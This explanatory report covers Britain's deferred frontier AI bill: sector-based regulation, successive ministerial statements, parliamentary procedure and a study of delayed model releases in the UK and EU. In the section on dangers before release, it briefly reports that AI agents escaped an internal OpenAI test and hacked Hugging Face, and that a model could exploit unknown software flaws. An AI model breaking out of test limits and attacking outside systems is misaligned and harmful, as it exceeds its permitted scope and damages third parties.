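# The United Kingdom's deferred bill on frontier AI

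## What is a frontier AI bill, and how does Britain regulate AI without one?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed British law that would place legal duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Labour Party promised such a law in its 2024 manifesto and won the election, but as of 6 December 2026 the government has not introduced a bill. Britain regulates AI mostly through laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes, such as data protection and product safety, which existing regulators enforce. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests the most advanced models by agreement with their developers.

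### Frontier models and the companies behind them

In its 2024 response to a public consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government defined a frontier model as an AI model that can handle many different kinds of task and is at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The definition is relative, so a model at the frontier in 2024 may not be there two years later, and any law that uses the term has to allow for that change.

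Only a few companies build such models, but many businesses use them. A software firm may adapt a frontier model into a tool for reading medical notes and sell the tool to a hospital. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer.

Regulators usually deal with the deployer, because the danger of an AI system depends largely on where and how it is used. In 2024 the UK government accepted this reasoning for the large majority of AI systems, but argued that the most capable general-purpose models might need different treatment. A flaw in one such model can cause harm in several sectors at once. Ministers gave the example of a biased model used in both a healthcare system and a recruitment system, producing discrimination in each. The hospital or employer may struggle to spot the fault, let alone fix it, because another company trained the model. Developers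 also had the "least clear legal responsibilities" of anyone in the chain. The Conservative government had therefore published the argument for duties on developers before Labour put its promise to voters.

The same ministers argued for waiting because rules made too early could miss the real risks, date quickly or stifle innovation. They would consider legislating only if voluntary measures and existing legal powers looked inadequate. A bill would also be hard to draft because it would have to define which models it covers. The ministers suggested adjustable thresholds that combined the computing power used in training with a model's scores on tests of risky capabilities. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) notes that a threshold fitted to today's leading systems soon goes out of date, while a broad definition can catch businesses whose products carry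 far less risk.

### Regulation by sector

The approach now in force dates from a white paper (a formal statement of government policy plans) of March 2023, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, to which the 2024 paper of the same name was the follow-up. In it ministers proposed five principles for AI:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable;
- their makers and users should be suitably open about them and able to explain their results;
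- they should treat people fairly;
- somebody should oversee them and answer for what they do;
- people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and obtain a remedy.

Ministers asked existing regulators to interpret these principles within their own fields. They created no new AI regulator and gave the principles no statutory force, because they wanted to keep the arrangement flexible while they were still developing it. A central government team would watch for risks across the economy and help the regulators coordinate. In early 2024 ministers wrote to more than a dozen regulators, including the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, asking each to publish its plans for AI by the end of April.

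Any binding rules on AI come from older or more general statutes. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which requires organisations to handle personal information fairly whether or not they use AI. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces competition and consumer law, and has reviewed the market for the large models that other products are built on. Product safety law covers AI in toys, electrical goods and medical devices, and the medicines regulator can require a manufacturer to withdraw an unsafe device. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination in employment, including discrimination that results from an employer's use of software. The Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, makes online services responsible for illegal content and for content harmful to children.

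Labour ministers kept this arrangement after they took office. The junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government wants regulators to deal with nearly all AI systems when they are used. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. By September 2026 the government had softened its position slightly. A spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework would always be enough, though Business Quarter noted that no new AI bill accompanied the remark.

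### A rejected job applicant

Recruitment is a fair test of the sector approach, because employers already use AI widely to summarise CVs and score candidates. Suppose an employer's tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. She may not know how it reached its result, but she knows which employer turned her down, and that employer has legal obligations to her. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that, under rules in force since 5 February 2026, an employer may leave such a decision entirely to a machine only with safeguards, including the applicant's right to challenge it. If the tool disadvantages her because of her race or sex, she can also bring a discrimination claim.

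The ICO (2024) audited several companies that develop or supply recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations, such as collecting less personal information and explaining its use to candidates. The companies accepted every recommendation in full or in part. The regulator then gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that it believed were using automated decisions in hiring, and they committed to improvements, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

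This doesn't prove that applicants now get fair treatment. The employers in the 2026 exercise came forward voluntarily, and the ICO says its findings came from engagement rather than an investigation. But a regulator backed by statute is responsible for the problem, and it has looked for faults, found them and told named companies what to change.

Existing law is weakest at holding the developers of the underlying models liable. In 2024 the UK government considered a hypothetical case in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which had built it on a foreign developer's model trained on biased employment records. A rejected candidate sues for discrimination. The law would commonly place liability on the accountancy firm, sometimes on the software company, and hardly ever on the developer whose model contained the bias. The Joint Committee on Human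 Rights, made up of MPs and peers, identified the same problem among real companies in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm.

### A dangerous capability before release

A developer might discover, while testing a model that no customer has used, that it can break into widely used software. Something close to this happened in 2026. In April, the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. According to The Next Web, Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic at first gave access only to a group of launch partners.

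If the company had decided to sell the model to everybody, it is hard to say which British regulator would have been responsible for objecting. The ICO's powers concern personal data, and a program can search for software flaws without processing any. Product safety law applies to goods that a manufacturer places on the market, and an unreleased model has not been placed there. The model has also not yet cost anyone a job or exposed anyone to illegal content on a website. Each regulator might find a reason to act later, once a business in its field had adopted the model or a criminal had misused it. The UK government conceded in 2024 that general-purpose systems do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train them.

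AISI is the body best equipped to find such a capability, but it is not a regulator, and its main recourse would be to talk to the developer about safeguards. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (BIST Committee) listed ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to a model and the lack of any power to restrict or halt its deployment.

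An unreleased model can also do damage during testing. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) escaped the limits of an internal test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two months later the BIST Committee included the absence of mandatory incident reporting in its list of gaps.

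### How a promise becomes an Act

A British government that wants to fill such gaps by statute normally starts from its manifesto, the programme a party publishes before an election. A manifesto is not legally binding. But under a custom known as the Salisbury Convention, the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, will not block a bill at second reading if it fulfils a manifesto commitment, according to the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*.

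The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament and lists the bills that ministers intend to introduce. In the speech of 13 May 2026, the government announced 37 bills. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the speech contained no plans for further regulation of AI.

A bill enters Parliament only when someone introduces it, in either House. It then goes through the following stages:

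| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| First reading | A clerk reads out the title and Parliament publishes the text; there is no debate or vote |
| Second reading | Members debate the bill's general principles and vote on whether it should continue |
| Committee stage | Members examine the bill clause by clause and can amend it |
| Report stage | The whole House considers further amendments |
| Third reading | Members hold a last debate and vote |
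| The other House | The same stages follow, and amendments pass back and forth until both Houses agree |
| Royal assent | The monarch formally approves the bill, which becomes an Act |

Governments with a majority seldom lose their bills in Parliament. According to the Institute for Government, the Commons last defeated a government bill at second reading in 1986 and at third reading in 1977. The frontier AI bill has never had a first reading, which comes before both, so MPs have had no bill to amend or vote on.

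Much may remain to be done after a bill receives royal assent, because an Act can give ministers the power to write detailed rules later, known as secondary legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers such a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Elizabeth Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that ministers had not used it by October 2026.

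Members of either House who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills. These go through the same stages as government bills but mostly lack the parliamentary time that government bills get. UK Parliament's *Making laws* explains that MPs enter a ballot for the chance of a debate, and that those who miss out can still introduce a bill, though the House may not discuss it. Many members use the procedure mainly to draw attention to a subject. The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill that would have created a national AI authority, began in the Lords in the 2023–24 session and fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. *The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, by the law firm Kennedys, dates its return to 4 March 2025, and *Part 1*, a guide by the law firm RPC, reports that it then got no further than first reading.

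A government can also legislate on AI more quickly by adding a clause to a bill that is already moving through Parliament, since members can propose entirely new clauses at committee and report stage. Ministers tried this in October 2026 with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about the cyber security of essential services. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Adding a clause this way means ministers don't have to wait for a place in the next King's Speech, but the clause misses the second-reading debate in the House where they add it.

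### Separate and combined laws

A government writing an AI bill must choose how much it should cover. A separate law, sometimes called unbundled, deals only with frontier risk. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, is an extreme example that would only prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence and enforce the ban. A combined or bundled law also covers present harms, such as discrimination in hiring, or other AI questions, such as copyright. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a broad, dedicated AI Bill that would create a new regulator, ban the most dangerous uses and set graded rules for the rest.

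The case for a separate law is that it would affect few companies and raise few side disputes, so it should be easier to draft and pass. Parliament could also tailor the law's duties to models that may be dangerous before anyone has bought them.

The case for a combined law is that the same models underlie present and future harms, so one statute can divide responsibility between developers and deployers without leaving gaps. A combined law would also benefit people whom AI already affects, and their support may help pass the frontier provisions.

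## What did Labour promise, and how often has the bill been put off?

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. In November 2024, ministers said a bill would follow within about a year. They postponed it twice in 2025 and left it out of the King's Speech in May 2026. In December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that Britain should not pass such a law at all.

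At first ministers kept the plan for a bill but postponed it. In June 2025 they turned to a larger bill, which would take longer to prepare. By the end of 2026 Reynolds was arguing against the law itself, so the bill no longer had a planned date.

### One sentence in the manifesto

Labour made the promise in one sentence of its manifesto, in the chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*. The party said it would make AI models safe by placing "binding regulation" on the few companies that build the most powerful ones. In the same sentence it promised to outlaw the making of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The regulation would have governed how a few companies build and test their products, whereas a deepfake ban makes it a crime for a person to use a tool in a certain way. Ministers later pursued the deepfake ban separately,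 through other legislation.

Labour set no deadline for either measure, although in the same chapter it promised to introduce its employment legislation within 100 days. It also did not explain what the AI companies would have to do or who would enforce the rules.

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman before the election and technology secretary after it, had been more specific. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, he said in February 2024 that a Labour government would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their testing. An opinion article, PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, quotes him as saying that Labour would put the existing voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and require frontier labs to release their safety data. The original idea was modest, since Parliament would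 be turning safety commitments that companies had already made voluntarily into legal duties.

### The 2024 King's Speech

The new government set out its plans on 17 July 2024. In *The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024), the King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. He was firmer about other plans, saying, for example, that "a Bill will be introduced" to create an independent football regulator.

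In the published text, the name of a bill appears in brackets after most of the legislative promises, but not after the sentence on AI. Four of the 40 entries in the accompanying list are draft bills, which a government publishes for comment before it settles the final text. Ministers could therefore have listed an AI bill without having one ready, but they chose not to.

GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* says ministers pulled an AI bill from the July 2024 King's Speech at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. The Independent reported only that the speech did not include the full AI bill that earlier reports had predicted. Neither account shows that anyone had drafted a bill, and Bird & Bird found nothing about the law's contents in the speech or the briefing notes. Ministers had not yet given a date for the bill, so its absence is probably better described as a missed first opportunity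 than as a postponement.

### A bill within a year

Kyle gave the first date for the bill at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, when he pledged to legislate in the next year. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was working and the bill would make such agreements legally binding on the leading developers. It would also turn AISI, then part of his department, into a body at arm's length from ministers. An extract from the newspaper's report, in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, quotes him saying this would give the institute the independence to act fully in the public's interests.

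Accounts differ on whether Kyle promised the bill in the current parliamentary session or the current parliament. Tech Monitor reported that he would present it in the current session, and the law firm Linklaters understood him the same way in *UK’s new government makes moves on AI safety*. In the extract on Slashdot, he promised it in the current parliament. A session usually lasts about a year, whereas a parliament runs from one general election to the next and can last five. If he meant the parliament, ministers could introduce a bill as late as 2029 and still keep the promise. But in all three accounts Kyle also said that the legislation would come in the next year, and it did not.

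Kyle wanted the bill to be short. Computing reported that he had assured technology firms it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", one to which politicians keep attaching measures on other subjects. One of its two purposes was to give the voluntary agreements legal force. In early December he told MPs that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the code became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). The law would have mattered mainly if a company stopped cooperating or never started.

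Lord Vallance, then a technology minister, described the bill more fully in the House of Lords on 21 November 2024. The transcript is titled *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the parliamentary record. Vallance said the government had committed to binding requirements on the handful of companies with the most advanced models. The law would focus on the systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", and would put AISI on a statutory footing. Existing regulators would keep dealing with the use of AI in their own sectors. He also promised an "extensive consultation" as part of the bill.

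Peers had also asked him about mandatory safety testing. Vallance replied that the voluntary model, which had made big companies want to come to the institute, was "the correct one". That is hard to reconcile with Kyle's plan, announced two weeks earlier, to make the testing agreements binding. Vallance may have meant only that cooperation had worked so far, but the two ministers had given different impressions of their bill's central duty when the government was most committed to passing it.

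In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas but now did not expect to bring it to Parliament before the summer, because they wanted to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. The report gave no indication that they had changed what the bill would do.

### A larger bill

Kyle had earlier ruled out loading the bill with other measures, but in June 2025 the Guardian reported that he now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill covering both safety and copyright in the next parliamentary session. That session was unlikely to begin before the spring of 2026, so the frontier rules would be at least a year late.

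The second delay also brought a larger bill. A short bill on frontier models needed agreement with a handful of developers. The larger one also needed some settlement between AI companies and the creative industries over the use of copyrighted work to train models, a dispute ministers had been struggling with since they took office. If the copyright talks stalled, the frontier rules would be delayed too.

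In September 2025, before the larger bill had passed, Keir Starmer, the prime minister, moved Kyle to the business department and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* noted that Kyle left amid growing criticism of Labour's failure to deliver binding regulation.

By 17 November 2025, a year after Kyle had promised a narrow bill for 2025, joining the two subjects had left the government unwilling to say when it would legislate or what the legislation would cover. In a Lords exchange that day, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), a peer asked whether it would not be extraordinary for ministers to hold talks on copyright and then bring forward no bill. The junior minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that it would be premature to decide "the nature or timing of legislation" before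 those talks ended. A parliamentary group on AI and copyright was to hold its first meeting the next day.

Kendall gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee at the start of December. In a debate on AI safety on 10 December, two MPs interpreted her evidence differently (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the committee, said Kendall had assured the committee that she would legislate wherever there was a need, but had not committed to an AI bill. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said she had suggested that there would be no generally applicable AI legislation in this Parliament.

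Both accounts may be right, since a minister can close particular gaps as they come to light and still decline to bring in a general AI Act. Kendall had told MPs that the government would look at what more it could do about the risks of chatbots. But if Spencer's account is accurate, there would be no general bill until after the next election, a much longer delay than that of June 2025. It is less clear whether this also ruled out a narrow frontier bill, which would apply only to a few companies.

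Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who had called the debate, wanted an urgent, cross-party AI bill. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson, Victoria Collins, asked when the bill would come to Parliament. Spencer complained that the uncertainty damaged public trust and business investment, but warned against copying the European Union's approach.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government does "not speculate on legislation" and that he would keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation ahead of bringing forward any legislation". In November 2024 Vallance had said that ministers would launch a consultation as part of the bill, but thirteen months later Narayan would not confirm that either was coming.

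### The 2026 King's Speech

Kyle had postponed the bill to the session that opened on 13 May 2026, but the King's Speech that day contained no AI bill, narrow or comprehensive. When peers discussed the omission three weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the promise on frontier AI a manifesto commitment "abandoned without explanation".

The closest thing to an AI measure in the speech was a bill on regulating for growth. Baroness Lloyd said in the same debate, on 4 June, that it would let businesses test new products, including AI, in a "sandbox", a controlled setting where regulators can relax some of the usual rules. The bill would place no duties on the developers of frontier models.

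Two of Lloyd's Labour colleagues pressed her on the original promise during the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Alexander asked when the government would launch its consultation on AI regulation, whether it would consider regulating AI at the point of development, and whether it would require high-risk systems to be tested before use. Lord Watson reminded her of the 2024 King's Speech and asked why ministers had dropped the policy. In her main reply, Lloyd gave no date for a consultation. She restated the policy of regulating most AI systems when they are used, and added that ministers had written to 19 regulators in January asking for their plans.

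Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked Lloyd again why the government had changed its approach. But he described the abandoned commitment as a promise to legislate across sectors, which Labour had never made. Lloyd answered the question as he had put it and again defended leaving AI to each sector's regulators.

Lloyd's answer explains why Britain has no general AI regulator, but not why it has no frontier law. Vallance had also argued for leaving sectors to their regulators in November 2024, but he gave that as the reason for confining the bill to frontier developers. Eighteen months later, Lloyd used the same argument to defend having no bill.

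Lord Tarassenko, a peer without a party, had tried to carry out part of the promise himself by proposing a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, much as Kyle had planned. The bill was not drawn in the ballot.

Narayan was a little more open to legislation when he appeared before MPs on 8 July. The Business and Trade Committee (now the BIST Committee) records the session in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that AISI had no legal power to make companies hand over their models before release, and asked whether Narayan found that satisfactory. Narayan said the choice of a legal mechanism was "secondary to the outcome", which was for Britain to be among the best places in the world at checking models before deployment. He thought the voluntary arrangement was already achieving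 this, and that anyone who wanted to replace it had to show that the change would help. He was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point.

Maynard then quoted a warning, from a report by AISI, the technology department and outside experts, that AI could cause serious and even existential harms without government intervention. He asked what action would be proportionate. Narayan stressed that existential harm had a low probability but said he took it seriously. He proposed understanding the models better, investing more in AI, and making society resilient to attacks and failures, but he did not propose a law.

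### A new prime minister and no technology department

Within two weeks of that hearing, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. Kendall left the government on 20 July (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Burnham sacked Kyle as business secretary in the same reshuffle, so both of the technology secretaries who had been responsible for the bill were now out of office.

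Burnham also abolished DSIT, the department that had led on AI. He faced immediate questions over the decision on 21 July (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). The next day peers used an urgent question to press ministers about what would happen to AI and science policy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). A week later Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the new prime minister had scattered responsibility for technology across the government. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

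Narayan kept the AI brief and moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work. Other parts of DSIT's work went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Reynolds. When Narayan gave a speech on AI and security at Imperial College London on 12 October, the official text, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, was published under both departments' names.

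The change of government also ended a plan that the public had not known about. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers under Starmer had begun work on compulsory tests for AI models before release. If the report is right, ministers had privately returned to something close to Kyle's 2024 idea. The evidence is much weaker than for the public statements, since it rests on a newspaper report about unpublished work. Narayan did not mention any such work on 8 July, even though Maynard was asking him about precisely that power. But he refused to rule out a statutory footing, which fits the report. The report also suggests that the government's position was less settled than Lloyd had made it sound in June.

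### From an open question to a refusal

A bill looked possible again for a time in the autumn of 2026. Narayan said that "nothing is off the table". Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee, wrote to him on 16 September asking about the government's approach, and Narayan (2026) replied a week later. He denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation and instead enclosed an article he had written for the Times. He wrote that the government was examining how its institutions and rules needed to respond, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

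He sounded different a few days later at the Labour conference in Liverpool, where he called for countries to strengthen their defences against AI risks, according to Ahmed (2026) in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. At a conference event run by Politico, he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

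John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a civil claim from the owner, which is a commercial risk for the developer rather than a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't address the companies Labour had promised to regulate, those behind the most powerful models. The leading ones train their models abroad and sell them in Britain, so the difficulty of building superintelligence in Britain does not make those models safer.

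Even so, the remark did not quite rule out a bill. Narayan was responding to calls for a law against superintelligence, and could reject a bill as pointless but still support one that seemed useful. In October the government also proposed its AI clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so it was not against all new powers over AI companies.

Burnham, meanwhile, emphasised international agreement. He told the Labour conference that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to put AI "centre stage" and develop a new global code. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that nations must urgently agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents this as a matter for countries to settle together.

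Reynolds was the first of Burnham's ministers to argue directly against a frontier law. In a BBC interview on 6 December, he rejected calls for new legislation to slow or regulate frontier AI, saying Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and thought no country could pass such a law on its own. Shortly before the interview, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6 had called in a speech for testing before release to become the norm. Less than three weeks before it, Byrne's committee had included the lack of legal powers over frontier models in its list of ten gaps. Byrne maintained that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

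Kyle had wanted the law to make the testing agreements binding, and Reynolds was now rejecting that measure. His objection applies to any British frontier law that developers dislike enough to withhold their models, however short the law is and whenever it is introduced. He did not ask for more time or a better draft. However, he was speaking in a television interview, which carries less weight than a published policy, and Narayan's September letter had ruled out no options.

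### The statements in order

| Date | Speaker or document | What they said about a bill | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | Binding regulation for the handful of companies with the most powerful models | None given |
| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech | Ministers will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" | None given; no AI bill on the list |
| 6 November 2024 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | A bill will make testing agreements binding and AISI independent | 2025 |
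| 21 November 2024 | Lord Vallance, technology minister | Binding requirements, after an "extensive consultation" | None given |
| February 2025 | The Guardian, on ministers' plans | Ministers have delayed the bill | Summer 2025 at the earliest |
| June 2025 | The Guardian, on Kyle's plans | A "comprehensive" bill will cover safety and copyright | Next session, from spring 2026 |
| 17 November 2025 | Baroness Lloyd, junior minister | Too early to decide the nature or timing of legislation | None, pending copyright talks |
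| 10 December 2025 | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | The government does not speculate on legislation | None |
| 13 May 2026 | King's Speech | No AI bill among the 37 announced | None |
| 4 June 2026 | Baroness Lloyd | Regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use | None |
| 8 July 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | Legislation is secondary to the outcome, but possible | None |
| 23 September 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | The full range of interventions is under consideration | None |
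| Late September 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | He will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" | None |
| 6 December 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds, business secretary | Britain should not pass a frontier law or make testing compulsory | None; he opposes a bill |

By one count, the government has put the bill off three times. It moved the expected date twice, in February and June 2025, then missed the later date by leaving the bill out of the 2026 King's Speech. This count excludes Reynolds's statement, which is better described as a refusal. After June 2025 no minister publicly gave a new date, so the government had no timetable for most of the period.

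The distinction affects what reviving the bill would require. In early 2025 ministers needed only to find parliamentary time for a short bill. After June 2025 they also had to resolve the copyright dispute or separate it from the frontier rules again. To satisfy Reynolds, they would have to show that developers would keep supplying Britain under a binding law, or get other countries to act at the same time.

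### No draft and no consultation

The government has published neither a draft of the frontier AI bill nor a consultation on it. Vallance promised the consultation in November 2024, Narayan still spoke of it as a possibility in December 2025, and Baroness Alexander asked in June 2026 when it would launch.

Ministers did consult on copyright. Vallance announced that consultation in the same speech in which he promised one on the AI bill, and the government opened it the following month. Nobody outside government has had the same chance to comment on the frontier rules. Kyle's and Vallance's descriptions leave out most of what a developer would need to know, including which models the law would cover, what a company would have to hand over and when, and what would happen if it refused.

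## Why has the government kept putting it off?

No single explanation fits every delay, and ministers have given different reasons at different times. In early 2025 Labour sources said the government wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. By that summer a dispute over copyright had become part of the bill, and in December 2026 the business secretary argued that a British law could leave the country without access to the best models. The priority ministers give to growth, the changes of minister and the hope of an international agreement may also have played a part.

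### Access to foreign models

Jonathan Reynolds's argument rests on the fact that the technology is made mainly in the United States and China, as IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) notes. Britain cannot force foreign companies to sell there. A developer facing a British testing duty would weigh its income from British customers against having to hand over a model, wait for the results and perhaps change the product. It could accept the duty, launch later in Britain than elsewhere, or stay away. Reynolds fears that Britain would legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", as quoted by Constantin. He added that having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

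He also argued that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). This is true of models that foreign companies train and use abroad, which a British law could hardly stop. But a duty to test models before release has the more modest aim of finding dangerous capabilities before British customers can use them.

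Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. A company may be more willing to disclose a flaw to a body that cannot punish it. Lord Vallance told a Commons committee in February 2025 that it was important for the big companies to want to work with the institute, according to Parliament's transcript. The fear is plausible, but the public evidence for it is one newspaper's account of what unnamed officials think. The BIST Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access either.

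Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee accepts that most leading developers are based outside British jurisdiction, but a law can apply to the sale rather than the company's location, just as safety rules apply to an imported toy. Both men could be right, because Byrne was describing Parliament's legal power and Reynolds was predicting how companies would respond if Parliament used it. Their disagreement is over whether developers value the British market enough to accept the terms.

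There are some reasons to think they would. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues for compulsory testing before release and notes that most frontier companies have already agreed to voluntary safety principles, known as the Seoul principles, which could largely meet the need. A law that required only what companies already promise would add little work, though it would add penalties and stop companies from quietly dropping the promise. Six days before Reynolds spoke, Andy Burnham told MPs that some people in the AI companies thought intervention was needed, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Companies that want governments to intervene may still prefer one international rule to a separate British one.

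The access argument does not explain why Labour promised the law. Most leading developers were foreign in 2024 too, and Peter Kyle still planned to bind them. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, in which the government had sought powers over foreign AI companies less than two months before the interview.

### The GovAI study of delayed releases

The best evidence on whether regulation keeps models out of Britain is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares each model's release in the EU and the UK with its release in the United States. For models that arrived late or not at all, it gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.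 The companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

Seven per cent of 375 releases is about 26 in eight years, including both short delays and models that never arrived. None of the 26 was the top model of its day on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU had to wait for a top model once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but software developers there could build on the model as soon as Americans could. Meta had the worst record, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in Britain. Delays also became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that reached Britain or the EU late.

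The study cannot prove that regulation caused the delays, because it could not observe what companies would have done under different laws and inferred their motives from public information. It found 68 cases across both markets and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. It pointed to other causes in nine more, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Companies also have some incentive to blame regulators for delays that suited them for other reasons.

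The difference between the two markets gives some support to the researchers' judgement. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to clarify how the laws applied to language models. More models arrived late in the EU, as one would expect if regulation delayed releases. Other differences, such as the number of languages a product has to support, could also have contributed.

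Even if the researchers are right about the cause, the rules were mostly about data protection, not frontier safety. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the GDPR, the main European data protection law, accounted for most of the regulatory delays. Companies had particular trouble with training on personal data and with products that handle images, sound or video. A commentary in Fortune (2025) gives the example of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which launched elsewhere in late 2024 but was still unavailable in Britain and the EU in January 2025.

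The EU's AI Act is closer to the law Labour promised, because it places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. GovAI's researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release. But those duties had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. The study therefore offers little support for Reynolds's prediction but does not rule it out.

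Smith cites the 7% figure to argue that regulatory friction is already delaying British access to frontier models. That claim goes further than the study, because the figure includes delays with other causes and the researchers found no British delays among public releases in the most recent months. Smith has a stronger point that Britain depends on foreign models for uses such as finding software flaws. But a country that depends on foreign models can lose access to them without passing any law. The researchers report that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. They suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

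### Pressure from Washington

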